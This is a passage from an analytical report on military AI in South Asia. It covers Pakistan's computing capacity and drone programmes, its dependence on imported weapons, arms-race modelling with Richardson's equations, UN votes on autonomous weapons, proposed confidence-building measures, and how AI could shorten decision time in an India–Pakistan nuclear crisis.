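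Pakistan's other known AI computing is privately owned. Umer (2026), in *The High Stakes of Pakistan's Push for AI Sovereignty*, estimated four months before Sky47 opened that national capacity was concentrated in one Karachi data centre with roughly 3,000 GPUs. He gives no source and does not name the operator, which may be Data Vault. Khan's *Pakistan launches first locally hosted AI cloud* reports that Data Vault runs an AI cloud with the phone company Telenor for businesses and public institutions. If Umer's estimate is right, Pakistan had about 8 per cent as many GPUs as India's national pool, or as many as India plans for its secure government cluster.

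Umer concludes that Pakistan should not train giant models. He recommends distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one and run it on local machines. This is sensible advice for a country with little computing power, but distillation would not make Pakistan independent of foreign developers. Umer cites an American university team that built a reasoning model for $450 and another that spent less than $50. Both teams started from open weights published by the Chinese company Alibaba.

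Electricity is much less of a constraint than chips and the foreign currency to buy them. In May 2025 the government earmarked 2,000 megawatts of surplus power for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, according to Arab News' *Pakistan unveils national AI policy to boost innovation, jobs and ethical governance* (2025). That is more than 230 times the capacity of Sky47's first site.

### What the armed forces have shown

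The table applies the report's five grades to the main military items. None has reached "independently measured".

| Item | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The air force's AI centre | Announced | Stated aims from 2020; no named product |
| Huawei-based cloud in the air force's technology parks | Announced | Plans and construction, no reported military user |
| Local attack drones and autonomy software | Demonstrated at most | Shown at a July 2026 exhibition |
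| Interceptor drones | Demonstrated | The army says it has tested them |
| Chinese and Turkish aircraft, drones and air defences | Fielded | Air force video; their use of AI is mostly unspecified |
| Autonomous systems in May 2025 | Claimed as used in combat | The prime minister named no system |
| A military language model | None | No known announcement |

The Pakistan Air Force announced its Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in August 2020. Air Chief Marshal Mujahid Anwar Khan, then head of the service, said the centre would develop AI for military and civilian purposes and help bring it into air operations. Profit's *PAF establishes center for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that the centre would develop sensor fusion and contribute to a planned stealth fighter.

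Some of these aims may never have been the air force's. *Pakistan Air Force Delves Into Artificial Intelligence Development* (2020), an analysis by the defence publication Quwa, noted that the scope of the centre's work was not public and suggested what it might do. Profit's article shares several phrases with Quwa's but is more definite about what the centre would do. For example, Quwa contrasted AI research with manufacturing radar modules, whereas Profit reported that the centre would remove barriers to research on such modules.

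Quwa's most convincing and least dramatic suggestion was to predict when parts of the air force's JF-17 fighters will fail. Pakistan already owns thousands of hours of flight data from these jets, which carry many instruments. Engineers could use the data to train a model to recognise the changes in temperature or vibration that come before a failure, so that mechanics could replace the part in time. This would require neither a language model nor a large computing cluster.

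Later accounts of the centre offer little more detail. Aatif (2025), in *Can Pakistan's AI policy save it from the tech war?*, refers to a collaboration with Chinese developers but names no product. The air force may well have useful software that it keeps secret.

The air force also runs the National Aerospace Science and Technology Park, which has sites in Rawalpindi, Lahore, Karachi and Kamra. Startup.pk reports that Khazana Cloud has been developing a large data centre across these sites with hardware from China's Huawei. This links the military and computing more closely than Sky47 does, since the air force is the landlord. But the sites are also meant for commercial customers, and it is unclear whether any air force unit will use the machines. Pakistan would depend on a Chinese company for the computing equipment itself, not just for buildings and cooling.

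There seems to be no public report of a Pakistani counterpart to EKAM or Jigyasa, the Indian Army's language-model services. Pakistan's IT ministry wrote in its 2024–25 yearbook that it had developed a language model but, according to Chitral News' *Pakistan Develops Its Own AI Language Model*, gave no details of the model's abilities, uses or release. Senior officers have spoken about AI only in general terms. Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the military's spokesman, said that the armed forces could and should use AI but did not say how they do so, according to UA.News' *Pakistan military says it is ready for drone warfare*. Admiral Naveed Ashraf, the naval chief, told graduating air force cadets in November 2026 that AI was transforming warfare but did not name a system (Gilani (2026), in *AI, Information Technology Reshaping Modern Warfare*).

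This silence is only weak evidence that Pakistani officers don't use language models. A national shortage of computing would not stop them, since a single server can run an open-weight model. India's generals also publicise their software much more. Bhattacharjya, for instance, describes a robot that the Indian Army developed for its border fence with Pakistan and that uses AI to detect people and recognise faces. Some of the apparent gap between the two countries must be a difference in publicity.

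### Local drones and the 60 per cent

Pakistan's domestic industry is more visible in drones. The IT ministry, whose AI policy leaves out defence, hosted a robotics exhibition in July 2026. According to Quwa's *Pakistan Takes the Plunge in Pursuing Military Drones* (2026), defence was clearly a lead driver of the country's drone industry at the event. The exhibits included several loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive on it. The state-owned manufacturer HIT showed two, the D-248 and S-369, and the company NaqCoDE showed its Ateed and Nasr. A second company, Beyond Koncept, had turned its Muhassir drone boat into an explosive one.

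Gradient Aerospace's Atlas may be the most relevant exhibit for AI. It is a perception stack, software that turns readings from a drone's sensors into a description of its surroundings. A drone that can recognise landmarks or a target by itself doesn't need a constant radio link, so jamming will not necessarily stop it. Without a constant link, however, the operator has less chance to call off an attack, which matters if the software has mistaken a bus for an army lorry. It is unclear from public descriptions how much of this Atlas can do outside an exhibition. Quwa considers large-scale production the industry's next hurdle.

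At the exhibition the prime minister claimed that Pakistan makes more than 60 per cent of its drones, as Samaa TV (2026) reported. He did not explain what he was counting. If Pakistan had, to use invented numbers, 65 local loitering munitions worth $20,000 each and 35 imported drones worth $5 million each, the local share would be 65 per cent by number but less than 1 per cent by value. "Locally produced" could also include drones that Pakistani workers assemble from imported engines, cameras and chips. Pakistani companies now make some piston engines for drones, but a drone with a local airframe and engine can still need an imported processor to recognise targets.

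The prime minister also said that Pakistan had used advanced autonomous systems effectively in the May 2025 conflict and called home-grown systems a core part of national defence (Pakistan Today's *PM says autonomous defence is integral to security* (2026)). His reported remarks do not establish that those systems were Pakistani or used machine learning. Even an autopilot that follows a programmed route is autonomous in a limited sense.

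### Software that comes inside weapons

A video released by the Pakistan Air Force on 7 September 2026 showed how much of its equipment is foreign. In *Pakistan fields new air-defence systems*, Mandal identified the Chinese HQ-17AE missile system and two Turkish air-defence weapons, the Şahin and the Korkut, none of which Pakistan had previously shown in operation. The video also included Chinese J-10C fighters and Wing Loong II drones, Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and Akinci drones, and Pakistan's own Shahpar-II drone.

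Buyers of the HQ-17AE, a Chinese air-defence system, get advanced software without having to develop it. The radar, missiles and control equipment fit on one vehicle, which the manufacturer says carries eight missiles and can engage four targets at once. The software has to distinguish aircraft from birds and ground reflections, track each aircraft and guide missiles towards those the crew decides to attack. Pakistan needs money, trained crews and time for delivery, but it does not have to collect years of radar recordings or train a model, which the Indian Army did for its electronic-intelligence system.

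Speed is the main advantage of this route, and a large one. The manufacturer has already paid for development and corrected many early faults, perhaps with data from other customers. Pakistan's poor access to GPUs hardly matters because the supplier did any training before delivery. A domestic language model would not help Pakistan shoot down drones next year.

But not all of this software is AI. Mandal's account does not mention machine learning in the HQ-17AE, and ordinary automation can also follow and rank targets. It is safer to say that Pakistan imports automated weapons, some of which probably contain AI, than to count each delivery as a transfer of AI.

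Pakistan gives up some control in exchange. During the May 2025 fighting, the Indian Army reportedly modified its electronic-intelligence software within days. If an imported system does not recognise a new Indian drone, Pakistani engineers can fix it only if the supplier has given them the code or a way to load new data. Otherwise they must ask the manufacturer, which may be slow to respond or may want Pakistan's recordings of the drone in return. Without the code, they would also struggle to find a hidden fault or work out why the software selected the wrong target.

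An embargo would take longer to weaken Pakistan. Weapons already delivered would keep working through a short war, but they would gradually become less useful without missiles, spare parts and updates. China has strong reasons to keep supplying Pakistan against India. Its support would be less certain in a crisis that Beijing wanted to end, and Pakistan could not easily replace its main arms supplier. Turkish drones reduce this dependence somewhat. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan is not in an arms race with India* (2025) quotes Chaudhry as saying that Pakistan is open to technology of any origin. However, each additional supplier makes more work for the engineers who must connect the equipment.

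A Chinese missile battery, a Turkish drone and a Swedish radar aircraft do not automatically exchange data. Each manufacturer uses its own message formats and may refuse to reveal them to a competitor. Quwa argued in 2020 that Pakistan's air force could not buy sensor fusion off the shelf. It would have to develop the software itself or accept a supplier's conditions, such as buying that supplier's hardware. Link-17, Pakistan's own data link, may do more for the country's independence than a national chatbot would, because if Pakistan controls the software that combines the sensor data, it can replace one foreign sensor without rebuilding the whole network.

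India faces many of the same problems, since it uses Russian air defences, French fighters and Israeli drones. It has more control than Pakistan because it builds command software and models itself. However, Sarvam's agreement with the joint headquarters had produced no reported order by late November 2026, when Pakistan's imported air defences were already in operation.

### How far Chinese help with AI is confirmed

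Chinese companies have openly helped build Pakistan's civilian computing, and China's sales of weapons with advanced software are well documented. The evidence that China has helped Pakistan develop military AI is much weaker.

Aatif's article is a typical source. She mentions CENTAIC's "reported collaboration with Chinese defence AI" without saying who reported it or what the partners made. Such a collaboration is plausible given how closely the two air forces work together, but her article does not confirm it. She also quotes several sentences from Pakistan's AI policy that are not in the version on the ministry's website, including a description of AI as "a determinant of national power". She may have used a different draft. Her list of partnerships includes one between a university in Chengdu and PAF-IAST, a technical university whose "PAF" stands for Pak-Austria Fachhochschule. A reader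 could easily mistake this partnership for an air force project.

Some commentary also describes ordinary weapons as AI-powered. Pakistan Today's opinion piece *AI's induction into Pakistan's traditional battlefields* (2025) calls the Chinese PL-15E an "AI-powered" missile and credits it with heavy Indian losses, but gives no evidence that the missile uses AI. The PL-15E finds its target with a small radar in its nose, a method that missiles used decades before modern machine learning. The article also says that India accused Pakistan of using AI with Chinese help in 2019, but cites no Indian official.

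The real-time information that China reportedly gave Pakistan in May 2025 does not show whether China has supplied Pakistan with military AI. Chinese analysts may have used AI to process satellite images before passing them on, or examined them without it, and Pakistan would have received much the same information either way. Better evidence would be a contract, a named program with a Chinese developer, or software recovered from a captured drone.

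### Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and others

The smaller states of South Asia have no comparable rivalry to motivate spending on military AI, and far less is public about their armed forces. In the Maldives, the Qatari phone company Ooredoo plans to offer governments, businesses and start-ups access to GPUs, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. The plan is civilian, and NVIDIA does not mention a military customer.

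There is no well-known example of the armies of Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal or Bhutan using general-purpose AI. That is only weak evidence that they don't, because journalists and researchers examine these forces much less closely than India's or Pakistan's. An officer who translates a letter with a commercial chatbot leaves no public record, and neither does a headquarters that installs an open-weight model on its own computer.

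The smaller states' armies could adopt language models cheaply, since the smallest useful ones are free to download and run on a phone. Testing the models would be harder, because a small army has fewer engineers who can find errors or planted instructions, and published tests rarely cover Sinhala, Nepali or Dzongkha as thoroughly as English.

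## Arms competition between India, Pakistan and China, and attempts to limit it

In an arms race, rivals build up their militaries in response to each other. Countries can also arm at the same time without racing. For example, if India and Pakistan both buy drones because drones have become cheap and effective, neither would buy fewer if the other stopped. Mutual restraint can slow an arms race, since each side's restraint removes part of the other's reason to buy, but it has little effect on purchases that both would make anyway.

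### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pioneer of weather forecasting, devised the best-known model of an arms race between the two world wars. Let x be India's effort on military AI and y Pakistan's, in any common unit. Two equations give the speed at which each grows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The reaction terms, k and l, measure how much each country speeds up its own effort for every unit of the other's. The braking terms, a and b, represent cost and fatigue, which slow a country more as its own effort grows. The last terms, g and h, cover every reason to arm that is unrelated to the rival, such as another enemy or industrial policy.

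Both efforts settle at a steady level if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the brakes exceeds the product of the reactions. Suppose a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1. With reactions of 0.3, ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, so the race settles. Growth stops when 0.3y − 0.5x + 1 = 0. The two countries are identical, so x = y, which gives 0.2x = 1 and a level of 5 each. With reactions of 0.6, kl is 0.36 and exceeds ab. Each country's growth is then 0.1x + 1, which is always positive and increases as x rises. If both start from zero and time is measured in years, each reaches about 17 after ten years and 64 after twenty.

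Small changes to the example can move the result a long way.

| Version of the example | India settles at | Pakistan settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No reactions (parallel modernisation) | 2 | 2 |
| Reactions of 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reactions of 0.3, and India's other reasons double (g = 2) | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Reactions of 0.3, and Pakistan's brake weakens (b = 0.3) | 10 | 13.3 |
| Reactions of 0.6 | No limit | No limit |

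No data exist to estimate these numbers for military AI in the region. Neither India nor Pakistan publishes yearly figures for its spending on it, and much of the effort sits inside budgets for radars, drones and communications. Even perfect figures would be of little use at first, because after one year each country in the example stands at 0.8 with no reactions, 0.9 with reactions of 0.3 and 1.1 with reactions of 0.6. The model can show how a change in one country passes to another, but it can't forecast this competition. It also assumes that governments react automatically, but they can choose to react less, or answer an expensive drone with a cheap jammer.

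### Which purchases answer the rival

A purchase looks like part of a race if the buyer names the rival as the reason, or if the equipment counters something specific the rival has. Analysts more often make this case for Pakistan. Sahar Khan, an independent analyst, writes in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that Pakistan's army is investing in AI-assisted surveillance, cyber tools and drones mainly to counter India's growing technological advantage. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia*, Dalir Khan, a Pakistani academic, also presents Pakistan's military AI centres as a response to India. He argues that the two countries may be heading deeper into a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe.

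Both accounts are plausible, but neither quotes a Pakistani officer or budget document that gives India as the reason for an AI purchase. The timing is at most weak evidence that Pakistan was responding to India. India created its Defence AI Council in 2019 and Pakistan's air force opened its AI centre in August 2020, but armed forces in many countries were setting up AI offices in those years. India and Pakistan had also fought an air battle in February 2019, which gave both a reason to modernise. Pakistan's military denies that it is in an arms race, according to a 2025 Express Tribune report titled "Pakistan is not in an arms race with India".

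The evidence is better for drones. Pakistan's army has tested interceptor drones, most likely in response to the attack drones India used in May 2025. APLN also reports that the Pakistan Air Force held the Golden Eagle exercise in February 2026, with AI-supported networks, strike drones flying alongside crewed aircraft, and jammed communications. Pakistan would want to practise for those conditions after the 2025 fighting, but most modern air forces train for them too.

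India's stated reasons for pursuing military AI seldom concern Pakistan alone. In *AI, deterrence and the new battlespace*, retired Major Akash Mor and the consultant Sumit Kaushik argue for military AI without mentioning Pakistan. They cite American, Chinese and Israeli programmes, India's start-ups, and the fact that more than 75 per cent of advanced chipmaking is in East Asia. The analysts Bhattacharjya interviewed warned of widening technological gaps with China and the United States. Pakistan features more in Indian arguments for military strength in general. For example, Hindustan Times' *Pakistan's military build-up and the strategic test facing India* (2026) argues that India has the advantage but must keep modernising to hold it.

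India may be racing China in military AI, but it isn't trying to match China's spending. Bhattacharjya reports that by 2022 the government had promised each of the three armed services ₹100 crore a year for AI, about $36 million a year in total. Estimates of China's annual spending start at $2 billion, more than fifty times as much. The Indian figure leaves out later funds and the Chinese one is uncertain, but only very large errors could account for the gap.

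The war in Ukraine is a clearer influence. Retired Lieutenant General Raj Shukla told Bhattacharjya that Ukraine's AI-assisted command system lets it detect and destroy Russian vehicles and infantry within five or six minutes along a front of 600–700 kilometres. He wants India to copy the approach on its borders with Pakistan and China. Shukla credits the system to Alex Karp, the American technology entrepreneur who runs Palantir, which an Indian official named as a model in May 2026. The Ministry of Defence therefore seems to have based at least part of its procurement list on the war in Ukraine.

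Wars involving Iran offer similar lessons, but their link to arms purchases is harder to document. In June 2025, a month after the India–Pakistan ceasefire, Israel attacked Iran and disabled air defences partly with drones its agents had hidden there. India buys Israeli drones and Pakistan borders Iran, so planners in both countries must have studied the campaign. Mor and Kaushik mention Israel's reported use of AI in targeting, but not the fighting with Iran.

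The national AI programmes of India and Pakistan show the least sign of an arms race. Neither provides for the armed forces, and Indian officials mostly defend domestic models as protection against foreign suppliers. Some rivalry for prestige is likely, since Pakistan announced its $1 billion pledge the same month New Delhi hosted an international AI summit. But the military competition is mostly in drones, air defence and sensors, and many of those purchases would probably happen even if the rival were not building up its forces.

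### The chain from Washington to Islamabad

Sood describes a chain of rivalries in which China responds to the United States, India to China, and Pakistan to India. This chain extends to military AI. The American military plans to integrate AI completely before 2030, according to Bhattacharjya, and China has been pushing its forces to adopt it for almost a decade. Mor and Kaushik note that China has made a strategic objective of "intelligentised" warfare, its term for war built around AI, and they argue that India cannot stay passive.

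In Richardson's model of arms races, a Chinese build-up affects Pakistan through India. It raises g, the term for India's reasons to arm that have nothing to do with Pakistan. Doubling g raises India's arms level from 5 to 8.1 and Pakistan's from 5 to 6.9, although neither has become more hostile to the other. Part of India's rise is a reaction to Pakistan's increase.

Runaway growth needs a loop, and India and Pakistan form one because each reacts to the other. A one-way chain cannot produce it alone, so if China ignored India, each Chinese increase would lead to only limited increases in India and Pakistan. China also affects the loop directly by arming Pakistan. Cheap or subsidised weapons weaken Pakistan's brake, and in the example, cutting it from 0.5 to 0.3 doubles India's level and raises Pakistan's even more. Free open-weight models may have a similar effect on software costs, though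 armies still have to pay for testing, data and trained staff.

Software also makes it harder for Pakistan to dismiss what India buys for use against China. A road or an artillery position in Ladakh is of no use in an attack on Pakistani Punjab. But if India had a program for combining sensor reports on the Chinese front, it could move that program to the Pakistani front in a day, although its engineers would still need local maps and data.

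This disagreement came up at the United Nations on 2 November 2026. Pakistan and Belarus sponsored a resolution on regional control of conventional arms in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It passed by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against. ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) quotes the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Bedi's objection that the text assumes security concerns "politely stop at their regional borders". He called preserving a regional balance unrealistic. In a separate vote, India also opposed a paragraph welcoming arms-control proposals for South Asia.

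Bedi did not name China, but India's position is hard to explain without it, because accepting a balance with Pakistan would leave India weaker against China. Pakistan, however, cannot ignore Indian forces just because India says they are meant for China. India has voted this way for almost thirty years, and officials told Indian Defense News (*180–2*, 2026) that the resolution had less support than the total suggests. They said the United States voted against its central paragraph, while Russia, most EU members and nearly fifty other states abstained on it.

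### Why secret software invites worst-case estimates

A state can count a rival's missile launchers by satellite, but it can learn almost nothing about the rival's software that way. Two drones that look identical may differ in their software, so that one needs an operator throughout the flight while the other can find a target alone. A software update can turn the first into the second overnight without any visible change.

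Planners who don't know what capabilities a rival has usually prepare for something close to the worst case. They would rather waste money, which a government can survive, than risk losing aircraft or a battle because they underestimated the rival. An officer who made that mistake would also have to explain it.

Public statements make matters worse because armed forces like to impress their own citizens. A cautious Pakistani planner may take the Indian Army's 94 per cent figure at face value. Lieutenant General Chhibber told Bhattacharjya in January 2026 that people remain either in the loop or "on the loop" (supervising a system and able to intervene). In the same answer he said that work on "fully autonomous combat roles" was in progress. He might have meant anything from supply robots to armed drones that choose their own targets, and a cautious opponent would assume he meant the drones.

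Rumours can have the same effect. Bhattacharjya describes social media videos of a patrol robot on the Chinese side of the Himalayan border and notes that nobody had verified them.

In the Richardson example, suppose each country overestimates the other's effort by a factor of two. A reaction of 0.3 then has the effect of 0.6, and a competition that would have settled at 5 would instead grow without limit, even though neither government has become more aggressive. Secrecy could also slow a race, since a country cannot respond to a program it doesn't know about. But both armies advertise their AI while concealing how well it works, so their rivals know enough to worry but can't judge how serious the threat is.

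### Votes at the United Nations

Pakistan has called since 2013 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval. According to APLN, Pakistan wants binding international rules that preserve human control, while India resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, voluntary norms within existing humanitarian law. India also wants states to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, and has opposed parallel efforts elsewhere.

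| Vote | For–against–abstained | India | Pakistan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164–5–8 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | In favour, at the committee stage | Neither opposed nor abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
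| Regional arms control, First Committee, November 2026 | 180–2–0 | Against | Sponsor | Did not oppose |

The United Nations list for 2023 shows India as one of five states opposed to the autonomous-weapons resolution. Support for such resolutions has stayed high. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports a General Assembly vote of 166 to 3 in December 2024, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the First Committee voted 156 to 5 for a text that warned of "an emerging arms race", according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a page by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The campaign's later page, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, reports 163 states in favour in 2026.

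India is more willing to support general language about military AI. It voted for the 2025 resolution on the subject but abstained on two paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, explains that India accepts that humanitarian law governs armed conflict but does not accept obligations from human rights law there, including for military AI. India would therefore accept rules about distinguishing soldiers from civilians but not, for example, wider duties to investigate each death that an AI system contributed to.

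The resolution on AI in nuclear command demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names nine opponents, including six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. The other three, China, India and Pakistan, are not among them. This doesn't prove that they support the resolution, since they may have abstained, but the three seem closest to agreement on human control over nuclear weapons.

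None of these resolutions is binding, and the large powers have moved away from rules. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its 2025 successor, fearing a step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The 2025 resolution provided for three days of talks in 2026.

Talks under the weapons convention have moved slowly as well. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons. About 100 wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The review conference in November therefore gave experts two years to draft an instrument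 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement was "still open".

Even a strong treaty would not cover most of the Indian and Pakistani systems in use. It would apply to a drone that picks its own target, but probably not to software that ranks targets for an officer who approves them within seconds.

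Each country's position suits its circumstances. India has more engineers and money for autonomous weapons, so binding limits would constrain it more than Pakistan, while flexible rules let it use that advantage. Pakistan may still be sincere, but its companies exhibit loitering munitions and its prime minister praises autonomous systems, so India has some reason to doubt how far Pakistan would restrict itself.

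### The military AI summits and Pakistan's promised law

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has produced voluntary documents. About sixty states endorsed those from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. India endorsed neither, China endorsed the Hague text but not the Seoul one, and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating states signed the declaration. The United States and China, the two leading military AI powers, did not sign, so India has little reason to fear isolation if it doesn't either.

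Pakistan's prime minister promised "clear legislation" and an ethical framework for autonomous systems at the July 2026 robotics exhibition, Samaa TV reports. Pakistan had apparently not published a bill by late November. A law could deal mainly with drone licences and accidents and leave weapons to the armed forces. To matter to India, it would have to cover the military, define which decisions a person must make, and give someone outside the chain of command the power to check compliance.

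### Agreements that predate military AI

India and Pakistan already have several agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. Their diplomats wrote none of them with AI in mind.

| Agreement | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations, 1988 | Neither side attacks the other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists every January | Command and communication networks |
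| Airspace, 1991 | Combat aircraft normally stay at least 10 km from the other's airspace | Specific rules for drones |
| Missile tests, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile flight tests | Cruise missiles, drones and software trials |
| Nuclear accidents, 2007 | Immediate notice of a nuclear-weapon accident that risks fallout or war | Faults in conventional weapons |
| Hotlines | Direct calls between the armies' operations chiefs and between senior diplomats | Any duty to explain what an automated system did |

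The gaps in these agreements predate AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly acknowledge the mistake until two days later. The notice agreement did not apply because it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. The agreement on nuclear accidents did not apply either, because the missile carried no nuclear warhead.

Still, the agreements have lasted surprisingly well. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, and their military operations chiefs used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. Both arrangements are inexpensive and require neither side to give up weapons.

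A 1996 agreement between India and China forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of their disputed border, and soldiers largely kept to it in the deadly clashes of 2020. Everyone present can see or hear whether somebody has fired a gun, but they would have no similar way to check compliance with a ban on a particular kind of software.

### Proposed guardrails

Sahar Khan argues in her APLN commentary that India and Pakistan can reduce the risks of AI without broad arms control. Her most politically feasible proposal is that both publicly commit to keeping any nuclear launch under human control. Neither government has shown support for autonomous nuclear decisions, so neither would have to give anything up. The American and Chinese presidents made a similar commitment in November 2024.

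Nobody could verify the pledge, however. Neither country would let the other inspect its command system, and "meaningful human control" could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds. India might also object to a declaration shared with Pakistan but not China. Each government could word and issue its own parallel statement, which would avoid some of that problem. Pakistan would probably object that the pledge is too narrow, since it has long tied nuclear restraint to limits on conventional forces, a connection India rejects.

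Khan also proposes a channel for drone incidents, with agreed ways to establish who launched a drone and to calm the situation. The two armies could run it over their hotline at almost no cost. It would help most when both governments wanted to correct a mistake, such as a surveillance drone that lost its link and crossed the border, and much less if one of them was lying. During most of the May 2025 fighting, Pakistan denied sending the drones that India was shooting down. India might fear that Pakistan would use the channel to disown drones flown by militants or smugglers, and Pakistan would not want to reveal launch sites. The two could check some claims against wreckage, but sharing radar tracks would reveal how well each side's radars work.

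Her "pause-and-verify" rule is the most practical measure because neither side needs the other's consent. During an unclear alert, operators of automated air defences would get a second confirmation before adding new kinds of target. A crew could keep shooting at drones it had already identified but would have to check before firing at, say, a crewed aircraft. The rule would also reduce friendly fire, which gives each country its own reason to adopt it. However, confirmation takes time, and an attacker who knew about the pause could try to exploit it. Outsiders could not verify that a country was following the rule, but the country would benefit even if its rival did not follow it.

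An informal understanding against cyberattacks on infrastructure near nuclear command systems would be the hardest to carry out. Each side would need to know which networks the other considers off limits, but sharing a list of them would reveal potential targets. Without a list, a hacker who entered an ordinary military network might not know that nuclear units also used it. Spying makes this worse, because an intruder who is only copying messages may at first look the same as one who plans to disable the network. India would want to keep its ability to disrupt Pakistani conventional forces that share those networks. Pakistan, which has the smaller conventional force and a strong interest in hiding its arsenal, would be reluctant to describe the networks.

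Dalir Khan goes further in his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggesting data-sharing and joint exercises. Neither seems likely while the governments still dispute how many aircraft they lost in 2025. He also recommends prioritising defensive uses such as surveillance and early warning. But sensors that warn of an attack can also find targets, and the rival cannot inspect the software to check which purpose it serves.

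The rivalry affects even modest resolutions at the United Nations. In 2019 Pakistan abstained on an Indian resolution about reducing nuclear danger that it had previously supported. Its diplomat accused India of seeking room for a limited war below the nuclear threshold, according to The Nation's *UN panel passes Pakistan's draft with big majority*. Yet India did not force a vote in 2025 on Pakistan's resolution on regional confidence-building measures, which the First Committee adopted by consensus, according to Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions*. India resists limits on its forces far more than it resists advance notice, hotlines and other ways of avoiding accidents. Extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles and large drone exercises would fit that preference. It would require no definition of AI, and each side could check much of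 it with radar.

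## How AI could turn a crisis into nuclear escalation

AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), which deals with AI in conventional forces. Conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, aircraft, radars and headquarters, so software built for a conventional war may threaten nuclear weapons, or seem to.

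A government may escalate deliberately, for example to avoid losing a war, or inadvertently, by crossing a line that it did not expect its rival to care about. Escalation can also be accidental, the result of a fault or an unauthorised act. No public evidence shows that AI has pushed India or Pakistan towards nuclear use in any of these ways, so analysts can only ask what would have to go wrong, in what order, and how close past crises came.

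A computer launching missiles by itself is the simplest danger, but also the least likely. Neither India nor Pakistan has endorsed autonomous nuclear decisions. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in control. Pakistan is presumably one of them, because it endorsed the Seoul summit's document. India's published doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise a nuclear strike.

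### Less time to decide

India and Pakistan share a border, so their leaders would have very little warning of a missile attack with or without AI. A ballistic missile on its lowest-energy path flies for roughly √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, so the flight would take a little over six minutes, plus perhaps another minute while the engine burns. The other times in the table assume typical speeds, and some of the weapons listed could not fly the longer distance.

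| Weapon | 300 km | 700 km (about Islamabad to Delhi) |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Supersonic cruise missile (900 metres per second) | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile (250 metres per second) | 20 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Propeller drone (50 metres per second) | 1 hour 40 minutes | Nearly 4 hours |

AI in a warning system can lengthen the time leaders have to decide, as well as shorten it. Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile one minute after launch. Officers take two minutes to identify it and two more to reach the prime minister, who then has about a minute to decide. If software identified the missile in ten seconds, the prime minister would have nearly three minutes.

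Those extra minutes matter only if a leader intends to fire before the missile lands. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to do that. India typically stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, as Chernavskikh and Palayer note, and most outside analysts think Pakistan does too. Forces stored this way need far longer than a missile's flight time to get ready, so a false alarm would probably be over before anyone could act on it. Akhtar, writing for the Belfer Center, is more pessimistic, describing both countries' postures as high-alert, with "virtually no escalatory buffer" between them. But she also writes that neither signalled a higher nuclear alert in May 2025. Separate storage would offer less protection in a long crisis, since either side could quietly join warheads to missiles.

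AI is more likely to shorten the time leaders have to make decisions between rounds of fighting. If software can produce a list of targets within minutes, generals can offer the prime minister another strike before anyone knows what the last one did. They can also warn that mobile targets will soon move. The prime minister then has to decide quickly even though no missile is on its way.

This route to escalation can fail because a leader can say no, or simply wait. India waited fifteen days after the Pahalgam attack before it struck, and for most of the fighting Pakistan sent its drones at night, which left the two governments some hours between rounds. On the last morning, according to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first telephoned his Indian counterpart at 9.15 a.m., but they did not speak until 1.15 p.m. Clary,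 of the Stimson Center, thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what its general should say. Faster software would not have shortened that delay, but it could have let impatient commanders do more during it.

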